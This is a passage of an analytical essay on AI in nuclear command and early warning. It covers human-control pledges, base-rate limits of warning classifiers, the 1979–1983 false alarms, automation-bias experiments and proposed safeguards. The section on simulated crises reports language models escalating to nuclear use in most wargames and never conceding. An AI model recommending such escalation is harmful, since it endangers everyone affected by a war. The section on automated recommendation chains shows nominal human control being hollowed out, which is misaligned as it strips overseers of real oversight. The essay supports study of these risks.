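Every text here that mentions nuclear weapons opposes the system that launches them automatically, but none currently forbids the other two systems. Senator Gillibrand's bill would bar AI from selecting nuclear targets, which would forbid the system that drafts options, but the bill has not passed.

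The 2022 review forbids a launcher that waits for the president to choose a strike and then fires the missiles without any crew. The Biden–Xi sentence does not forbid it, and the Senate clause probably wouldn't either, since that clause covers only the decision to strike.

The Pentagon could also connect the classifier to the option drafter. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, imagines a fully automated chain that begins with sensor data and ends with a high-confidence recommendation to a national leader. He argues that this "technically satisfies" a promise to keep a human in the loop, even though the leader has no other information. He is wrong on a strict reading of the 2022 pledge, because it also covers the critical steps before the decision. The looser 2026 wording might allow such a chain if an officer relayed the recommendation.

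Public debate has mostly been about letting machines launch nuclear weapons. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, writes that most people think first of leaders handing a machine the decision to start a nuclear war. Lin knows of no serious proposal to do that. But Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, point out that at least two people, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued for an American version of the Soviet Dead Hand.

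Many specialists now worry more about the information that reaches the person who decides. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, told an audience in Washington that the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" rather than from AI having direct authority over the weapons (Shanahan, 2026, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*).

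### An accurate classifier that is usually wrong

Real attacks are so rare that most of a warning classifier's alarms can be false even if it classifies almost every case correctly. The numbers that follow are illustrative, since nobody knows the real ones.

Suppose the classifier examines 1,000 suspicious events a year, such as test launches, space rockets, reflected sunlight and equipment faults, and that a real attack happens once in a century. That is one attack in 100,000 events. Suppose also that the classifier detects 99.9 percent of attacks and raises a false alarm for 0.1 percent of harmless events.

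Over the century, the classifier will almost certainly detect the one attack. It will also raise the alarm for about 100 of the 99,999 harmless events. Only one of its roughly 101 alarms will be real, so a president who knows only that the alarm has sounded should put the chance of an attack at about 1 percent.

In general, if *p* is the share of events that are attacks, *s* the share of attacks the classifier detects and *f* the share of harmless events that set it off, then:

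$$P(\text{attack} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{sp}{sp + f(1-p)}$$

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Attacks detected per 100,000 events | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| The classifier raises a tenth as many false alarms | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| A second, independent source with the same error rates must agree | 1 | 0.1 | 91% |
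| The second source repeats one in ten of the first one's false alarms | 1 | 10 | 9% |
| In a crisis, one event in 1,000 is an attack | 100 | 100 | 50% |

A second independent source helps far more than a classifier that is ten times better. The Pentagon's rule that a satellite and a radar should both detect an attack follows this logic. But most of the benefit disappears if the two sources share even a tenth of their mistakes, which could happen if one AI model processed the data from both.

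The last row shows why warning teams consider politics as well as sensor data. The same alarm is much more likely to be real in a crisis than on a quiet day. A false alarm is also especially dangerous in a crisis, because the teams have good reason to believe it.

The example is crude. Real warning systems report the number of missiles and where they are heading, and hundreds of missiles look very different from one odd reflection. A classifier might therefore do much better on a large attack, but it would be hard to know how much better. Engineers can count false alarms on harmless events, but they can't measure the detection rate on real attacks because there has never been a nuclear missile attack. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), the research paper behind their article, lists this lack of data among the dangers of automating nuclear systems.

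### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

In November 1979, someone loaded a training tape into a live American warning computer, which then showed what looked like a Soviet attack. Lin argues that an AI combining all the sensor data would almost certainly have treated the attack as real, because a realistic tape contains the same data that an attack would produce. A person or machine had to check other information to identify the false alarm.

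Whether an AI could have caught the false alarm of 1979 would have depended on where it got its data. Officers checked with the radar and satellite stations, which had not detected any missiles. An AI with its own connection to the stations could have made the same check, but even a highly accurate one could not have done so if it read only the computer that held the false data.

In June 1980, a faulty computer chip made American warning displays show changing numbers of incoming missiles, although the sensors had detected nothing. AI might catch this sort of failure. Agahi describes software that looks for unusual patterns in sensor readings, and similar software monitoring the computers might have found the faulty chip sooner than people did.

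On 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that American missiles were on their way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the warning to be a computer error and did not report an attack to his superiors. He later explained that he would not have expected the United States to start a war with only five missiles, so he thought the alarm was probably false. Schwartz and Horowitz worry that another officer in his position may trust the system without questioning it.

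People stopped all three false alarms from going further, but having a human in the loop was not enough on its own. The Americans had other data to check, Petrov had a reason independent of the computer to doubt the alarm, and all of them had a few minutes to think. The three cases can't show how often people would succeed, because a failure might have led to a nuclear war that left nobody to study it.

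### People who take advice from a machine

Experiments give a better idea of how often people accept bad advice, though in much easier conditions. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China, to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. After five practice rounds, each person did ten rounds in which the aircraft were partly hidden and they had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice and could change their answer. The advice was described as coming from an AI or a human analyst, either well tested or still in testing, and was right or wrong at random.

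People in Horowitz and Kahn's study changed their answer after an AI's advice 23 percent of the time. The rate was about 20 percent for people with the least background in AI, 25 percent for those with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI and that more knowledge corrects this. Their figures measure reliance on AI, not error, because changing an answer was often the right thing to do.

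Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, did measure errors. In 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice, the cadets followed wrong advice 3.9 percent of the time and the civilians 9.0 percent. These percentages include rounds in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the researchers' statistical model estimates that cadets followed it about 8 percent of the time and civilians about 18 percent.

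The cadets also relied more on advisers described as well tested, while the description made little difference to the civilians. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers accounted for practice scores and knowledge of AI. This suggests that training helps but does not prove it, because the cadets took the survey three years after the civilians, when chatbots were much more familiar.

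Both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds. This figure probably exaggerates their distrust, because the number of rounds behind it suggests that it includes people who kept an answer the AI agreed with. Still, ignoring good advice can be deadly. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. The ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew did not believe it.

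A warning officer has more experience than a cadet and colleagues to consult, but cannot check an AI's assessment by looking at a picture. The officer may also have watched the system work correctly for years. Kahn and colleagues cite a review which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a machine is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. The rare mistakes of a more accurate warning classifier could therefore be harder to catch. The president is even less like the participants in these experiments, because a president would get the assessment second-hand and might never have practised questioning one.

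### A reason to remove the human on purpose

Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether a government could gain from giving up human control. In their scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia and threatens to use nuclear weapons if NATO attacks its forces there. They asked 800 British adults to each read one of two versions. In one, President Vladimir Putin would decide whether to launch. In the other, an AI system would launch automatically when it detected a NATO attack, and Western intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on.

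People who read about the automatic system put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than the other group did. They were also more willing to back down, and 20 percent of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group. The researchers repeated the experiment with about 1,060 more adults and 117 members of Parliament. The researchers found some support for their theory in all three studies but called the evidence "somewhat inconsistent".

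If the effect is real, a government that pledges to keep a human in the loop gives up a way of making its threats more believable. But the scenario left out the hardest part of making such a threat, which is convincing the other side that the system exists and is switched on. Even against the automatic system, more than 40 percent of people in the first study supported defying Russia. A survey also cannot show what a prime minister or president would do in a real crisis, and this one wasn't designed to test how officers treat a machine's advice.

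### Language models in simulated crises

The options an AI drafts depend partly on what it tends to recommend. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) reviews two studies from 2024. Rivera and colleagues found that several language models tended to escalate simple simulated conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

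Payne then had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Both sides chose their moves at the same time from 30 options, ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 percent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when losing. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but two of these came from a feature that occasionally replaced a model's choice with a more extreme one, to simulate accidents.

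GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. The deadline was the turn on which the game would end, often with one side facing defeat. It did not give the model less time to think, so it is a poor comparison for a president with ten minutes to decide. But the results show that a model that seems restrained in one test can behave very differently in another.

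Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) found much less nuclear use in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions about 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in fewer than 2 percent of answers and threatening to use them in 8 to 22 percent, depending on the model.

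The two studies differ less than they appear to. Payne's games lasted many turns and had winners and losers, and a single nuclear strike by either side counted. He also told the models that one leader had a high tolerance for risk. In the benchmark, a model made one recommendation, and no opponent responded to it.

When models draft options for planners, their inconsistency may matter more than their average answer. Jensen and colleagues asked every question five times, with the options in random order. All five answers matched on only 43 percent of the escalation questions. On 24 percent, a model chose a nuclear threat or strike in some runs but not in others. A planner who ran such software once could not know whether a second run would produce the same advice. The models also chose nuclear options more often when advising North Korea (31 percent) than when advising the United States (10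 percent), though the researchers note that some differences between countries may be appropriate.

Neither of the 2026 studies included people, so they cannot show whether these models are more aggressive than officers would be, or whether an officer would follow their advice. Both tested general-purpose models that newer ones have since replaced. A military system with its own data and instructions might behave better or worse, and finding out would require testing it.

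### The argument over whether a human is enough

Paul Scharre and Michael Depp argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (War on the Rocks, 2024) that AI in nuclear operations could have "world-ending effects" if governments used it badly. They also thought that, used well, it could reduce the risk of nuclear war by improving early warning and making it easier to retaliate after an attack. They wanted designers to account for the strengths and limits of both people and machines.

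Two years later, the magazine asked Scharre and Depp to revisit the argument. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they wrote that nuclear uses of AI were a low priority at the Pentagon for now. They called China's agreement on human control a valuable first step, of the kind they had recommended, but thought much work remained.

Shanahan finds little comfort in the slow pace because he expects AI to spread quickly through conventional command, surveillance and decision-support systems, which shape what nuclear commanders know. Nuclear AI may also have become a higher priority. The Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026) quotes the STRATCOM commander as saying in March 2026 that AI and machine learning were "now integral" to the command's mission, where they help to analyse large amounts of data.

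Others want more AI in the network. In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*, one speaker argued that AI tools are appropriate in nearly all of NC3, except for authorizing the automatic release of nuclear weapons. The argument is that AI can catch errors and give people more time. Agahi reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to reduce false missile tracks. If such a program removed nine out of ten false alarms, the odds in the base-rate example would improve as much as they do in the second row of that table.

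However, software that rejects false alarms can also reject a real one, so the Pentagon would have to weigh fewer mistaken warnings against a greater chance of missing an attack. A faster assessment helps the president only if the president gets the extra minutes. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), an Arms Control Today editorial, Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, predicts that AI will instead speed up warfare and leave less time for human judgment. AI could do both, since one side's faster analysis helps its own leaders but may also help it attack sooner.

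Kimball calls the human-in-the-loop principle "necessary" but "insufficient". The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a group that works to reduce nuclear risks, agrees. In NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (September 2026), Isabelle Williams writes that it is unclear what human control means if leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or if events move so fast that they have to. She adds that frontier model developers generally do not understand nuclear operations, and that many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

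A speaker in the Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems* (2026) said that AI in nuclear command might be destabilizing at first, but less so once people understand how to use it. The West Point results give this some support. But people usually learn to use a technology partly from its failures, and Shanahan warned that for some nuclear failures "there may not be a second chance".

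Almost everyone in this debate rejects automatic launch. They disagree about whether leaving the final decision to a human makes it safe to use AI earlier in the process. Peters (2026), writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how a conflict might escalate, but still thinks the risks of reducing human involvement in launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits.

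I think the evidence favours Kimball and Williams on this. The false alarms and the experiments suggest that a person protects against a bad warning only if they have some way to check it. This evidence does not show that AI makes the warning system worse overall. An earlier NTI paper found that AI in nuclear systems is "neither all good nor all bad", and that its effect depends on the use and the circumstances.

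### Turning the pledge into procedures

The most basic safeguard would be for the Pentagon to list the actions it considers critical and name who is responsible for each. Those people would need the means to disagree with the machine, as Gillibrand's bill and the European Leadership Network have proposed. Lin prefers phrases such as "meaningful human control" because they draw attention to what the person is supposed to do. He accepts that they have no firm definition, so they would not replace a list.

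The base-rate example suggests that at least one source of warning should reach the officers without passing through the AI warning classifier. The officers could then repeat the check that exposed the false alarm in 1979. This would slow the warning process slightly and limit how far the Pentagon could combine its sensors in a single model.

Lin also proposes that countries limit their own use of AI according to risk. He considers a use less risky when:

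- little depends on it,
- companies already use AI for something similar,
- people have time to review the results,
- there are clear criteria for judging how well it works,
- operators can isolate it if it fails and limit the damage.

Predictive maintenance does well by these criteria. A warning classifier does badly, because the stakes are enormous, the officers have only minutes, and nobody can test it on a real attack. An option drafter falls in between, because planners and lawyers can spend months reviewing its options in peacetime but would lose most of that time in a crisis.

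Testing would show whether the human check works. Jensen and colleagues recommend asking a model the same question repeatedly, changing the order of the options and the country involved, and separately testing any system a government sets up. The Pentagon could similarly test its officers by planting false assessments in exercises and counting how many they catch. It would also need to count how often they reject correct ones, since Kahn and colleagues found that whatever made cadets better at resisting bad advice did not make them better at accepting good advice.

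Fail-safe reviews could bring these checks together. NTI describes them as regular, independent and comprehensive reviews of how well a country prevents accidental, mistaken or unauthorized nuclear use. Williams wants every nuclear-armed state to conduct new ones that account for AI. Earlier reviews could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that governments can test them adequately, but she doubts that either assumption still holds. Such a review could also find AI that has entered through shared systems.

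Kimball wants the nuclear powers to make a formal joint commitment to human control, ideally a binding one, and to hold technical talks on "firebreaks", meaning automatic barriers in command systems that would block AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation. Lin doubts that governments could verify an agreement to limit AI. Satellites can count missile silos, but inspectors can't tell what a computer does without seeing its code, and a government could easily disguise the code's purpose. Firebreaks may still be worth building without an agreement, because they also protect the country that installs them.

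Giving leaders more time to decide would help more than any other safeguard, and it has little to do with AI. Kimball wants nuclear powers to move away from plans for prompt retaliation, and Lin notes that a country without vulnerable land-based missiles would not have to launch on warning. A president who can wait half an hour will find out whether the incoming missiles are real, whatever the classifier reported. Supporters of prompt launch still value it as a deterrent, and the Senate committee's bill would protect the current alert level of the land-based missiles.
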